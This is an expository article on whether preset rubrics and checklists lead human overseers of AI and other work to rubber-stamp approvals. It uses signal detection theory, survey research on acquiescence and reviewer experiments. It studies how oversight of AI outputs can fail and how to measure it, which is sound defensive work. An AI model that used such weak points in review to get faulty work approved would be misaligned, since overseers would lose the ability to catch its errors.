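# Do fixed rating rubrics push human overseers toward rubber-stamp approval?

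## What counts as rubber-stamping, and how can it be measured?

People who oversee AI systems, companies or clinical work often record their judgement on a form, meaning any set of questions or boxes fixed before the work came in. The reviewer is whoever fills in the form and can approve or object. Forms make reviewers' verdicts comparable and leave a record that a person was there. The worry is that they also make approval the easiest option, until reviewers sign off on work they have not examined. Testing this takes care, because a negligent reviewer would tick every box, and so would a diligent one if the work was good.

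### Rubrics and checklists

A rubric is a form with preset criteria, on each of which a reviewer gives a score or verdict. Raters, the people who score AI outputs, often use rubrics. Their scores can be used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI model on people's ratings of its outputs. Developers commonly use the ratings first to train a separate reward model, which predicts how people would rate new outputs.

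*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which an overseer judges an AI assistant's recommendation against set criteria. A user wants the best French restaurant in Nashville, and it must meet all three criteria of budget, food and service. The assistant recommends Chateau West, which fails on budget. The overseer reads a handful of customer reviews and accepts or rejects the recommendation. The overseers in the experiment were AI models, but a human rater could do the same task, using a rubric that might include the line "Does the restaurant fit the budget? Yes / No".

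On a checklist, the reviewer ticks items as done, present or satisfactory. Auditors use checklists to look for the risk of fraud. Ramos and Lyons (1997), in *Considering Fraud in a Financial Statement Audit*, a guide from the American accountants' institute, suggest asking "Is there proper segregation of duties between computer programmers and computer operators?", with columns for yes and no. "Yes" means that the client has the safeguard. They write that a "no" may leave the auditor's assessment of risk unchanged, but can point to a weakness that the auditor should report to the client.

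Other audit lists run the opposite way. *Fraud Risk Factors*, a book appendix that reproduces examples from a US auditing standard, includes "High degree of competition or market saturation accompanied by declining margins", and a tick there counts against the company. This property of an item, whether "yes" speaks for the thing under review or against it, is its keying. (The list makes no claim to be complete. The PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of US public companies, told auditors that its own risk factors were only examples and that they might need to consider others.)

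Surgical teams use a checklist from the World Health Organization (WHO). In the version in ACHC's *Surgical Safety Checklist* (2024), the item "Is the site marked?" has two boxes, "Yes" and "Not applicable". The item on whether the patient has confirmed their identity, the site, the procedure and their consent has only a "Yes" box. The allergy question has both "No" and "Yes". The missing "No" boxes make some sense because the WHO guidelines (2009) place these checks before anaesthesia to confirm that it is safe to proceed, so a team that cannot tick "Yes" should stop. But neither item has a box for recording an objection.

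Survey researchers describe two habits that could turn forms like these into approvals. Acquiescence is the tendency to answer "yes", "true" or "agree" regardless of the statement's content. Satisficing is giving a good-enough answer instead of making the effort an accurate one needs. *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991) distinguishes a weaker form of satisficing, in which people search their memory incompletely or with a bias, from a stronger form, in which they do not search at all.

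The effect of acquiescence, the tendency to answer yes regardless of content, depends on an item's keying, meaning whether a yes counts as approval or concern. Someone with this tendency approves the company when answering the question about programmers and operators, but raises an alarm when answering the list of risk factors.

### Where the line falls

Data protection regulators have had to define when human involvement in a decision is meaningful. UK law has special provisions for decisions based solely on automated processing, and these apply if no human was meaningfully involved. In ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the UK regulator calls for involvement that is "active and not just a token gesture or 'rubber stamp'". In EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor sets a higher bar, counting oversight as meaningful only if it improves the quality of the system's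 decisions. A reviewer who reads every case carefully but never improves a decision would seem to pass the UK test and fail the EU one.

For studying the effect of forms, the useful definition is narrower than either of these. Rubber-stamping is approving an item without a check that could have led to an objection, whether or not the item was sound. A nurse who ticks "site marked" without looking has rubber-stamped, even if the mark is there.

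A completed form shows that an overseer ticked the boxes, but not whether they examined the output. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) face the same problem in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, which is about auditing human oversight itself. They sketch checklist items that an auditor might use under the EU's AI Act, such as whether the overseer has a stop button and whether anyone has warned them about trusting the system too much. An organisation could satisfy every item while its overseers caught nothing. They also describe testing whether overseers detect a system's bad outputs, which requires far more resources and may not carry over from one setting to another.

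### Why a high approval rate proves nothing alone

When most items are sound, a reviewer can have a high approval rate and high accuracy without checking anything. Suppose 98% of items are sound. A perfect reviewer approves 98% of all items, but so does a reviewer who rejects 2% of items at random and lets through about 98% of the faulty ones. A reviewer who approves everything unread has an approval rate only two points higher and still gives the right verdict 98% of the time.

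Telling these people apart requires the truth about each item as well as the verdict:

| | Item is faulty | Item is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer objects | caught fault | false objection |
| Reviewer approves | missed fault | correct approval |

The approval rate counts correct approvals and missed faults together, without distinguishing between them. Accuracy combines caught faults with correct approvals, so when faults are rare, it depends mostly on the correct approvals.

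To measure faulty and sound items separately, let H be the share of faulty items that a reviewer flags and F the share of sound items that the reviewer flags. A reviewer who flags 2% of items at random has an H and an F of 2%. A perfect reviewer has an H of 100% and an F of 0%.

### Sensitivity and leaning

Signal detection theory converts H and F into two numbers that measure different things. Psychologists first used it to study perception, such as whether a listener can hear a tone, and later applied it to juries, medical diagnosis and factory inspection. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who oversee AI, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task.

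The picture behind the theory is simple. Each item leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Faulty items arouse more of it on average, but the two groups overlap: some sound work looks odd, and some faulty work looks fine. The reviewer objects whenever suspicion passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average faulty item and the average sound item as they appear to the reviewer. Leaning, written c, is the position of the threshold, or how much evidence the reviewer needs before objecting. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

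d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.80) is 0.84 because 80% of the area under the curve lies below that point. z(0.50) is zero, and shares under a half give negative numbers, such as −1.28 for z(0.10). A d′ of zero means that the reviewer cannot tell faulty items from sound ones. A c of zero means that the reviewer favours neither verdict, and a higher c means that the reviewer approves more of both sound and faulty items.

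Suppose a reviewer using form A flags 80% of faulty items and 10% of sound ones. Then d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.12, and c is about 0.22. With form B, the same reviewer flags 60% of faulty items and 3% of sound ones, so d′ is about 2.13 and c is about 0.81. If 10% of the items are faulty, the reviewer approves 83% of all items with form A and 91% with form B. The similar d′ values mean the reviewer discriminates about equally well with both forms, and the higher c means the reviewer wants more evidence before objecting on form B.

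Now suppose that the reviewer goes back to form A but approves every second item, picked without regard to its quality, without reading it. That is rubber-stamping in the strict sense. It halves both shares, to 40% and 5%. In a batch of 1,000 items, 100 of them faulty, the three cases look like this:

| | Approved | Missed faults | False objections | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form A | 830 | 20 | 90 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
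| Form B | 913 | 40 | 27 | 2.13 | 0.81 |
| Form A, half the items unread | 915 | 60 | 45 | 1.39 | 0.95 |

The approval rates in the last two rows are almost identical, although one reviewer reads everything and is slow to object, while the other skips half the work, which lowers d′. Accuracy is also a poor guide, because it rises from 89% to 93% between form A and form B even though the number of missed faults doubles.

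Is form B worse, then? That depends on what the mistakes cost. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work, gives the standard rule for the best threshold. The reviewer should object once the evidence is β times likelier to come from a faulty item than from a sound one, where

β = (share sound ÷ share faulty) × (stakes on a sound item ÷ stakes on a faulty item)

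and "stakes" means the difference between getting that kind of item right and getting it wrong. With 10% of items faulty and equal stakes, β is 9. With 2% faulty it is 49. The reviewer in the example objects at a ratio of about 1.6 on form A and 5.7 on form B, so at equal stakes even form B produces too many objections. Form A has the better threshold only if faulty items matter several times as much as sound ones. In surgery they plainly do. For restaurant tips it is less obvious.

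A strong tendency to approve can therefore be the right policy when faults are rare, although rarity may also make reviewers less vigilant. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds something similar in a model of people who take advice from an AI. In that model, a general tendency to accept the advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when the person is more accurate.

Stanislaw and Todorov explain that d′ is independent of leaning only if suspicion follows a bell curve for both groups of items, with the same spread in each. They call the equal-spread assumption "particularly suspect", and testing it requires graded ratings rather than yes-or-no verdicts. If the spreads differ, a form that changed only leaning could appear to change d′ as well. With small samples, a reviewer may also catch every planted fault, which gives an H of 1, for which z is infinite. The usual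 correction is to add 0.5 to the count of caught faults and to the count of false objections, and 1 to the number of items of each kind, before calculating the shares.

### Two questions about any form

The question of whether a form pushes reviewers toward approval has two parts. The first is whether the form shifts their leaning, so that they want more evidence before they object. The second is whether it lowers their sensitivity, so that they become worse at telling faulty work from sound work.

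A change in leaning and a loss of sensitivity need different remedies. Factory inspectors often detect fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, this is usually because they become less inclined to call an item faulty, not because they see faults less well, and managers have responded with remedies that would fail if sensitivity had declined. Similarly, different definitions of reasonable doubt in jury instructions change how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they tell the guilty from the innocent.

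Presentation alone can shift people's leaning, at least in the laboratory. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked unaided, and others saw an AI's recommendation, which was right 70% of the time. The recommendations lowered c by between 0.19 and 0.34, depending on what accompanied them, which means people accepted the theme on less evidence. The type of assistance had no significant effect on d′ or overall accuracy, so anyone who measured only accuracy would have missed the shift. The study tested recommendations rather than rating forms, and its word task was very different from an audit.

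Overseers can also shift toward objection. Chen and colleagues gave AI overseers recommendations with planted errors and varied how elaborately the assistant claimed to have checked its own work. The overseers rejected at least 99% of the faulty recommendations whatever the assistant claimed, helped by having the review that revealed the error always on screen. But more detailed claims changed how they treated sound work. The most susceptible model's wrongful rejections rose from 58% to 96% of sound recommendations as the claims grew more detailed.

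Comparative judgement removes the effect of a reviewer's leaning toward approval or rejection. The reviewer chooses the better of two items without scoring either, so no threshold is involved, and the share of correct choices reflects sensitivity, provided the reviewer has no habit of favouring the item in one position. However, the choice doesn't show whether either item was good enough to approve.

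Evidence about forms in surveys, auditing, surgery, software inspection and AI rating also divides into evidence about reviewers' leaning toward approval and evidence about their sensitivity to faults. Counts of approvals measure neither. Experiments that plant faults and report only how many the reviewers caught give the hit rate (H) but not the false-alarm rate (F), so a fall in H could come from a shift in leaning, a loss of sensitivity or both. To separate them, a study must also include sound items and count how many the reviewers flagged.

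## Do yes-or-no and agree-or-disagree questions make people agree?

Many approval forms consist of yes-or-no questions, and survey researchers have long suspected that people answer yes to such questions more often than they should. If reviewers share this tendency, called acquiescence, they will be more inclined to approve both sound and faulty items.

Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, reviewed the evidence that people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. In ten studies that presented both a statement and its opposite, an average of 52% of people agreed with the statement, but only 42% disagreed with the opposite. In seven studies, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, and 10% disagreed with both. Some experimenters asked no question and told people to guess which answer the experimenter had in mind, and people guessed "agree" much more often than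 "disagree". Krosnick put the average effect at about ten percentage points and found similar evidence for true-or-false and yes-or-no questions. People also get factual questions right more often when the right answer is yes, and these questions are closer to a reviewer's work than opinion questions are.

### Why people might say yes

Sociologists have tended to explain acquiescence as deference. In their account, respondents see the researcher as having higher status, take the statement to be the researcher's own view, and go along with it. The evidence for this is poor. Some studies found more acquiescence among people of lower social status, but just as many did not.

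Politeness should also matter less when nobody else is present. Zena (2021), writing for the website Clearer Thinking, analysed an anonymous online personality test taken by 703 Americans. Agreement depended mostly on how flattering the item was. Each step from an undesirable trait to a neutral one to a desirable one raised agreement by 0.9 on a scale from −3 to 3. After accounting for this, the general tendency to agree was only 0.2. Zena suggests that anonymity may have removed the pressure to agree, and concedes that people may have more good traits than bad ones.

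Psychologists have mostly explained acquiescence by personality, on the view that agreeable people also tend to agree with questionnaire items. Acquiescence is fairly stable in the short run. Krosnick reports a correlation of about .75 between people's scores a month apart, though only about .35 over four years. But a person's acquiescence on one set of questions poorly predicts their acquiescence on another. For two sets of yes-or-no items answered on the same occasion, the average correlation is .16, so scores on one set account for less than 3% of the variation on the other. Employers would therefore gain very little by trying to screen out natural yes-sayers when hiring reviewers.

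Krosnick's own explanation, from 1991, is that people satisfice, meaning they settle for an answer that is good enough. To answer a question properly, people have to work out what it means, search their memory, combine what they find into a judgement, and translate that judgement into one of the available answers. A person who satisfices weakly takes all four steps, but carelessly. Most people start by looking for reasons to agree, so someone who tires early has found only those. A person who satisfices strongly picks "agree" without searching their memory, because it is polite and easy to choose.

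On this account, people should acquiesce more when a question is hard, when they are less able to do the task, and when they are less motivated to get it right. Much of the evidence fits. People acquiesce more on difficult questions, when they are tired, and when someone has encouraged them to guess. They also acquiesce more on the telephone than face to face, which Krosnick attributes to feeling less accountable. Contrary to the account's prediction, people do not acquiesce more on topics that matter less to them.

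If weak satisficing is the right explanation, a question's keying could change what a tired reviewer looks for as well as which box they tick. A reviewer asked "Is the answer accurate?" would look for signs of accuracy, while one asked "Does the answer contain an error?" would look for errors.

### One claim, two versions

The cleanest way to measure acquiescence is to word a claim in two ways, so that "yes" affirms it in one version and denies it in the other. Hill and Roberts (2022), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, used this method for 53 questions in six online surveys, three in the United States and three in China, with about 8,000 respondents in total. The questions covered conspiracy theories, news stories and facts such as economic growth rates.

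Respondents saw a randomly chosen version of each question. One person might judge the statement "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump", and another "Pope Francis DID NOT endorse Donald Trump". Hill and Roberts counted "true" to the first and "false" to the second as belief in the endorsement, and "not sure" as no belief. Without acquiescence, the two versions should produce the same share of believers, apart from sampling error.

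On 52 of the 53 questions, the original version produced more apparent belief than the reversed one. Some gaps were small, such as the one on whether the Chinese government had created the coronavirus as a weapon. Others were large. Among Americans, 80% agreed that presidential candidates should accept a narrow defeat, but only 52% disagreed that they "need not" accept one. For rumours and conspiracy theories, the gap ranged from 43 points, among Chinese respondents asked whether Barack Obama was born abroad, to −12.5 points, on whether US officials planned the attacks of 11 September 2001. The American reversal of that last question, the one exception, was flawed because it claimed that officials had "tried to prevent" the attacks, which a person can reject without believing in a plot.

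One of the largest gaps concerned a real event. In October 2016 the director of the FBI told Congress that the bureau had found new emails relevant to its investigation of Hillary Clinton's private server. When the statement was that the director had alerted Congress, 64% of respondents agreed. When the statement was that he had not, only 22% disagreed. This reversal was also imperfect, because it added the words "kept to himself". But loose wording does not explain the general pattern, because Hill and Roberts found slightly more acquiescence on the 35 questions with a clean reversal (8.9 points on average) than on the rest (7.3).

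They also propose a correction. Let b be the share of people who would endorse the claim if nobody acquiesced, and let δ be the distance by which acquiescence moves the result. It pushes endorsement up in the original version and down in the reversed one:

p₁ = b + δ

p₂ = b − δ

Adding the two lines removes δ, and subtracting them removes b:

b = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

δ = (p₁ − p₂) / 2

For the FBI item, belief is (64 + 22) / 2, or 43%. Bias is (64 − 22) / 2, or 21 points, which is how much the original question overstated belief and the reversed question understated it.

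The correction assumes that δ is the same in both lines. Hill and Roberts call that assumption untested and advise researchers to publish the results for each version as well as the corrected figure. The assumption is doubtful when few people hold the belief, because acquiescence can then make many non-believers look like believers but hardly any believers look like non-believers. Suppose that 2% of people believe a rumour and that 10% of people, believers or not, say yes to anything. The original version yields 2% plus a tenth of the other 98%, which is 11.8%. The reversed version yields 2% minus a tenth of that 2%, which is 1.8%. Their average is 6.8%, more than three times the true figure. When believers and non-believers are equally likely to say yes to anything, the formula is exact only if half the population believes the claim.

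Under this model, the 42-point gap on the FBI item would mean that 42% of respondents said yes to either version. Another 22% endorsed the claim, which is 38% of the remaining 58%. If the yes-sayers believed the claim at the same rate, overall belief was 38%. If they had no idea and would otherwise have ticked "not sure", it was 22%. The same pair of results therefore supports a belief rate of 43%, 38% or 22%, depending on what one assumes about the yes-sayers. It is much more certain that the wording changed the answers than how many people believed the claim.

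### Careless respondents

Hill and Roberts also reported that less educated people acquiesced more, as the satisficing account predicts. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) reproduced the main finding but found that the education result came from a data error. The survey platform had recorded the education of 14 people who chose "none of the above" as −3105, and the analysis treated that code as a real value. Once they removed those 14 people, the pattern reversed, and respondents with postgraduate degrees seemed to acquiesce most, contrary to decades of survey research.

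Hill and Roberts published a correction, and in August 2025 Cruz and colleagues reran the experiment with some newer questions added. They used the original platform and a panel with a better record for honest and attentive answers. The odd link with education reappeared on the original platform but not on the better panel. They conclude that the link came from inattentive people and people who lied about their degrees. Attention checks weakened the link on the original platform but did not remove it.

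The effect was also much smaller on the better panel, though it did not disappear. The full gap between versions, p₁ − p₂, averaged 14.7 points in the original data, 11.7 points in the repeat on the same platform and 4.9 points on the better panel. By the formula above, the 4.9-point gap implies an acquiescence bias of about 2.5 points.

Careless respondents matter more to someone designing an oversight form than to a pollster, who can treat them as a source of error, because a reviewer clicking through a long queue may behave much as they did. The figure that applies to reviewers therefore depends on how carefully they work, and there may be no single figure. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026), which pools results from several samples, also found that the size of the bias varied with the people and the topic.

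Two further results from Cruz and colleagues fit poorly with the idea that people say yes because they don't know the answer. Acquiescence did not correlate with scores on a short test of political knowledge. Offering a "not sure" option, which should give people who don't know an alternative to saying yes, did not help either. On the better panel, wording mattered most when that option was available. Adding a "can't tell" box to a form may be worthwhile for other reasons, but these results are poor evidence that it would prevent acquiescence.

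### Asking for the judgement directly

Another remedy is to stop using "agree" and "yes" as answer options. Instead of asking whether people agree that their health is excellent, a survey can ask them to rate their health from excellent to bad. These options are item-specific, meaning that they are the possible judgements themselves, so there is no assertion to go along with. Respondents also don't have to convert their judgement into agreement or disagreement, which can be ambiguous. Someone who disagrees that they are "generally a happy person" might be miserable, might be neither happy nor unhappy, or might be happy all the time and find "generally" too weak.

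Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, tested the two formats in four experiments within the European Social Survey. Krosnick was one of the team. Respondents answered questions on the same topic in two formats, usually about an hour apart, and chance decided which format some of them received. A statistical model then split the variation in the answers into three parts: the opinion itself, a pull from the format, and random error. The measure of quality is the share that comes from the opinion:

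quality = reliability × validity

Reliability is the share of variation in the answers that is not random error. Validity is the share of that non-random variation that reflects the opinion instead of the format. A quality of 1 would mean that the answers depended only on what people thought.

| Topic | Countries | Item-specific options | Agree-disagree options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors and patients (two of three questions) | 14 | .74 to .76 | .18 to .40 |
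| The respondent's own job | 10 | .76 to .82 | .58 to .64 |
| Whether to admit more immigrants | 23 | .76 to .89 | .44 to .51 |
| Effects of immigration | 23 | .76 to .81 | .21 to .47 |

(In the experiment on jobs, the second format asked how true a statement was, which is a close relative of agree or disagree.)

Item-specific options did not always do better. On the third question about doctors, whether they keep the whole truth from their patients, these options scored only .21, below one of the agree-disagree versions. Patients are in no position to know, and a better set of answers doesn't help people who lack the information. Agree-disagree options also did better for jobs in Belgium. Adding more options made agree-disagree questions worse. On the effects of immigration, five options gave better answers than seven or eleven.

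In *Much ado about acquiescence*, however, Lelkes and Weiss (2015) found that item-specific questions were no more reliable or valid than agree-disagree ones. They compared the two formats in two waves of the 2012 American National Election Study, using questions about whether people feel they have any influence over politics. Item-specific questions were no more valid even among the respondents most likely to acquiesce, for whom the format should have helped most. Lelkes and Weiss suggest that either agree-disagree questions do little harm or item-specific ones don't prevent it.

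Other comparisons have had mixed results. A 2022 review in *Research in Social and Administrative Pharmacy* found that item-specific questions were more valid in three studies, agree-disagree questions were more valid in none, and six studies showed no consistent difference. On reliability, five studies favoured item-specific questions, two favoured agree-disagree and two found no difference. The University of Wisconsin Survey Center randomised 64 people between two versions of a scale about trust in medical researchers. The agree-disagree version was more reliable and neither was more valid, although people seemed to think harder about the item-specific one.

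The studies disagree partly because they measure quality differently. Lelkes and Weiss tested whether answers line up with related measures. Saris and colleagues used a quality score that falls when a format brings out any consistent response habit, including but not limited to acquiescence. For instance, some people use "strongly disagree" to show how certain they are, while others use it to show how far they are from the claim. The European experiments cover far more countries and questions, so they are stronger evidence on whether the format matters, but they don't establish that acquiescence is the reason. This may not matter much to a form designer, since item-specific options do no worse in most comparisons. Asking "How many factual errors did you find: none, one, or more than one?" is probably at least as good as asking people whether they agree that the answer is accurate.

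### Which way a form errs

"Is the answer accurate?" and "Does the answer contain an error?" call for nearly the same judgement, but they differ in keying, which is whether a yes approves the answer or objects to it. Acquiescence should therefore push a reviewer toward approval on the first question and toward objection on the second. A question's grammar doesn't determine its keying. For example, "Is the answer free of errors?" mentions errors, but a yes still approves the answer.

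The reviewer from the earlier worked example, who flags 80% of faulty items and 10% of sound ones, can serve to show the size of the shift. Suppose that this reviewer now answers yes without thinking on one item in ten, roughly the average effect that Krosnick reports. In a batch of 1,000 items with 100 faulty ones, the expected results are:

| | Missed faults | False objections | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
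| Judges every item | 20 | 90 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| "Is the answer accurate?", one reflex yes in ten | 28 | 81 | 1.92 | 0.38 |
| "Does the answer contain an error?", one reflex yes in ten | 18 | 171 | 1.79 | −0.02 |

Reversing the question changes which mistakes an inattentive reviewer makes, but it doesn't make the reviewer more attentive. Sensitivity (d′) falls with both questions because the reviewer has stopped judging a tenth of the items. Leaning (c) moves in opposite directions. When asked about accuracy, the reviewer misses eight more faults than a careful reviewer would. When asked about errors, the reviewer catches two more, but only by luck, and raises 81 more false objections.

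This opposition may not hold, for several reasons. A reviewer who approves out of courtesy to whoever did the work will say yes to "accurate" and no to "error", so reversing the question would not remove that bias. Zena's results suggest that courtesy could have a stronger effect than the tendency to agree, because flattery moved answers far more than that tendency alone. A reviewer may also avoid saying yes to the error question because it means writing the error up. The two questions also place the burden of proof differently, so someone who has found no mistake but isn't confident enough to vouch for the answer could honestly say no to both, which would look like the opposite of acquiescence.

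Mixing items where "yes" is favourable with items where it is unfavourable is an old remedy, but Saris and colleagues are sceptical of it. It puts people who agree with everything in the middle of the scale, without evidence that they belong there. Reversed statements are also harder to answer. An earlier version of the work, *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (2005), found that statements containing "not" produced less reliable answers. Scoring people who always agree in the middle is a more serious problem on an approval form than in a survey, because each item may matter by itself. Such a reviewer's total might look reasonable even though they missed a real fault and reported one that did not exist. Mixed items do have one use here, which is to reveal contradictions. If a reviewer says yes to both "Is the answer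 accurate?" and "Does the answer contain an error?", the contradiction shows a problem that would be hidden on a form with only the first question.

Hill and Roberts' averaging method works less well for oversight because its formula is inaccurate for rare beliefs, and faults are usually rare. It also estimates how many items reviewers think are faulty, but an overseer needs to know which items are faulty.

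### From respondents to reviewers

None of these experiments asked people to check a piece of work. Most respondents had to rely on memory. The American survey with the FBI item, for example, ran in December 2020, four years after the event. A trained reviewer with the evidence on screen has an easier question, more ability and, one hopes, more motivation, and on Krosnick's account all three should reduce acquiescence. The small gap on the better panel fits this account, as does the larger acquiescence Hill and Roberts found in China, where many of the questions were about American politics that respondents had little reason to follow.

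There are also reasons to expect some acquiescence to remain. Hill and Roberts found similar acquiescence on questions of political fact even when they paid people for correct answers, so a motive to be right doesn't eliminate it. *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* describes a tendency among test-takers to rate answers as correct regardless of their content. The effect should be weaker when an answer is plainly wrong, so acquiescence would mostly lead reviewers to miss subtle faults, which are also the ones they are most needed to catch.

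An organisation could easily test this directly by planting faults in a batch of work, randomly assigning each reviewer either the question about accuracy or the one about errors, and counting how many faulty and sound items reviewers flag. Judging by the survey evidence, a difference of a few points between the two wordings would not be surprising among careful reviewers, but a difference of ten or more would suggest that many of them were not reading.

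## What happens when objecting takes more work than approving?

On many forms, approving takes one click, while rejecting means writing a comment, entering a correction or sending the case to a senior colleague. These extra steps are usually justified, because an unexplained objection is hard to act on. But they also give an unsure reviewer a reason to approve that has nothing to do with the item.

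### A threshold set by effort

Suppose that a reviewer has read an item and thinks it has a chance p of being faulty. Let B be the value to the reviewer of catching a fault, and k the extra work of objecting, in the same units. Objecting brings in B only if there is a fault, but costs k either way, so the reviewer objects when

p·B > k

or, put differently, when p is greater than k/B. If B is 10 and k is 1, the reviewer objects to anything with more than a 10% chance of being faulty. If someone adds a mandatory report to the form and k rises to 4, the threshold moves to 40%. The reviewer now approves items that they think have one chance in three of being faulty.

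The earlier formula for β, the strength of evidence at which a reviewer should object, turns this into numbers of mistakes. The stakes on a sound item are k, the wasted work. The stakes on a faulty item are B − k, the value of the catch minus the work. With 10% of items faulty, β is 1 when k is 1, and 6 when k is 4. For the reviewer in the earlier examples, whose sensitivity (d′) is 2.12, a batch of 1,000 items would come out roughly like this:

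| | Approved | Missed faults | False objections | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little extra work (k = 1) | 784 | 14 | 130 | 2.12 | 0.00 |
| More extra work (k = 4) | 915 | 41 | 26 | 2.12 | 0.84 |

Only the leaning (c) has changed.

B is the value to the reviewer, which may be much lower than the value to the organisation. A missed fault might cost the organisation a lot of money but cost a reviewer on piece rates nothing. If B is 3 for the reviewer and k is 4, the threshold is above 100%, so the reviewer does better by approving even an item they know to be faulty.

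Extra work can also make reading pointless. Suppose that reading an item takes e units of effort and reveals for certain whether it is faulty, and that the reviewer's alternative is to approve everything unread. If a share q of items is faulty, reading pays when

q·(B − k) > e

With B at 10 and 10% of items faulty, the left side is 0.9 when k is 1 and 0.6 when k is 4. If reading an item takes 0.7 units of effort, a reviewer would read every item on the easier form and none on the harder one. On the harder form, the reviewer would be rubber-stamping in the strict sense, and d′ would fall to zero. So when objecting takes more work, reviewers could become more reluctant to object to what they have read, or they could stop reading. Researchers can tell which has happened only if they count both kinds of mistake.

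### Typing in the right number

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran such a study, *Bias in the Loop*, with 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it. For example, the screen showed a company's 2020 emissions in one category as 533, "according to the AI", and asked whether this was correct. Experts had already established the right answers. The researchers wrote the suggestions by hand, which let them control the errors. They modelled the errors on mistakes language models had made in earlier work: the wrong year, the wrong category, a garbled number, or a figure that broke the rules shown at the bottom of the screen.

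The experiment randomly varied three things. Some workers had to type the correct figure whenever they flagged one as wrong, while others only had to flag it. Some saw three correct suggestions at the start, while others saw three wrong ones. Some could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of their £1.95 fee, if they finished among the most accurate 10%. Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven tables, because the first three were part of the treatment. Four of those seven had a wrong figure and three had a correct one.

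Workers who had to type a correction flagged fewer figures than those who only had to flag them. They missed more faults, as the threshold rule predicts, but also made fewer false objections. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66% (p = 0.028), but a regression that adjusted for the workers' characteristics found no difference.

This looks like a shift in leaning. If the typing requirement had led people to approve figures unread, accuracy should have dropped, because approving unread was right on only three of the seven tables. The accuracy figures also say something about the size of the two changes. With four faulty tables and three sound ones,

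7 × (gain in accuracy) = 3 × (fall in false-objection rate) − 4 × (rise in missed-fault rate)

so if accuracy rose at all, the false-objection rate must have fallen by more points than the missed-fault rate rose.

One table may account for a good part of the fall in false objections. Its figure for BlackBerry was technically correct, but to recognise this, workers had to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% got it right. Anything that made workers flag less often would have improved the results on that table, whether or not they understood it.

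Workers may also have approved suggestions for reasons other than avoiding work. To correct a figure, a worker must first find the right one. A worker who looks for a better figure and finds none may correctly conclude that the suggestion was fine. Another may suspect an error but approve the wrong figure because they can't work out the right one. This second case would matter a lot in oversight, where reviewers can often tell that something is wrong without knowing how to fix it. The study can't distinguish it from reluctance to type.

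In their abstract, Beck and colleagues make the effect sound worse than it was. They write that requiring corrections "reduced human engagement" and made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions, but they don't mention that false objections also fell. In the results, they call the effect a "weak tendency" and the regressions "somewhat ambiguous". People who flag fewer figures may be just as engaged, particularly if their accuracy holds up. In the abstract of the journal version, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) no longer mention engagement, but they still report the missed faults and leave out the fall in false objections.

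The effect might well be larger in other settings. Typing a number takes little work compared with writing an incident report, and ten tables may be too few for it to become tiresome, as Beck and colleagues point out. But the crowdworkers had no stake in the companies' emissions, and a professional might care more about catching a fault.

Neither of the other two treatments made a meaningful difference. Workers who saw three wrong suggestions at the start did not become noticeably more suspicious of the rest. The bonus didn't improve accuracy either, perhaps because it was small and hard to win or because people were already doing their best on a difficult task. Workers caught 82% of the garbled numbers, but only 31% of the errors they had to understand the rules to catch.

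The strongest predictor of performance was the worker's attitude to AI, which Beck and colleagues had measured a week earlier in a seemingly unrelated survey that 1,230 of the workers completed. Sceptics missed fewer faults and were more accurate overall, although they made more false objections. The researchers could not assign scepticism at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results. More than half of the scored figures were wrong, which gave sceptics an advantage they might lose where faults are rare.

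Timing reviewers would do very little to identify the careless ones, because time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy. Workers spent an average of 55 seconds both on the tables they got right and on those they got wrong. After the regression adjusted for other characteristics, slower workers did miss fewer faults and were more accurate, but they also raised more false objections.

### When "yes" is the expensive answer

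Survey researchers have studied a similar problem for years. Many surveys contain filter questions, which determine whether a respondent gets more questions on a topic. *Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents* (Bach, Eckman and Daikeler, 2020) gives the example "Have you ever held a full-time job?" Anyone who says yes then has to give the dates, the weekly hours and the industry. In the interleafed format, these follow-up questions come straight after each yes, so respondents can learn that answering "no" gets them through the survey faster. In the grouped format, respondents answer all the filter questions before they see any follow-ups, so they learn about the follow-ups too late to avoid them.

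People say yes to filter questions less often in the interleafed format, where follow-ups come right after each yes, than in the grouped format, where all the filter questions come first. In *The effects of asking filter questions in interleafed versus grouped format*, Kreuter, McCulloch and colleagues (2011) found that this gap grew as respondents worked through more filter questions, which suggests they learned that a yes leads to more questions. The gap was also larger when the follow-ups were harder, which suggests that effort matters. Most of the topics were not sensitive, so embarrassment is an unlikely explanation. But the researchers found no evidence that the grouped answers were more accurate, and respondents left more follow-up questions unanswered in the grouped format.

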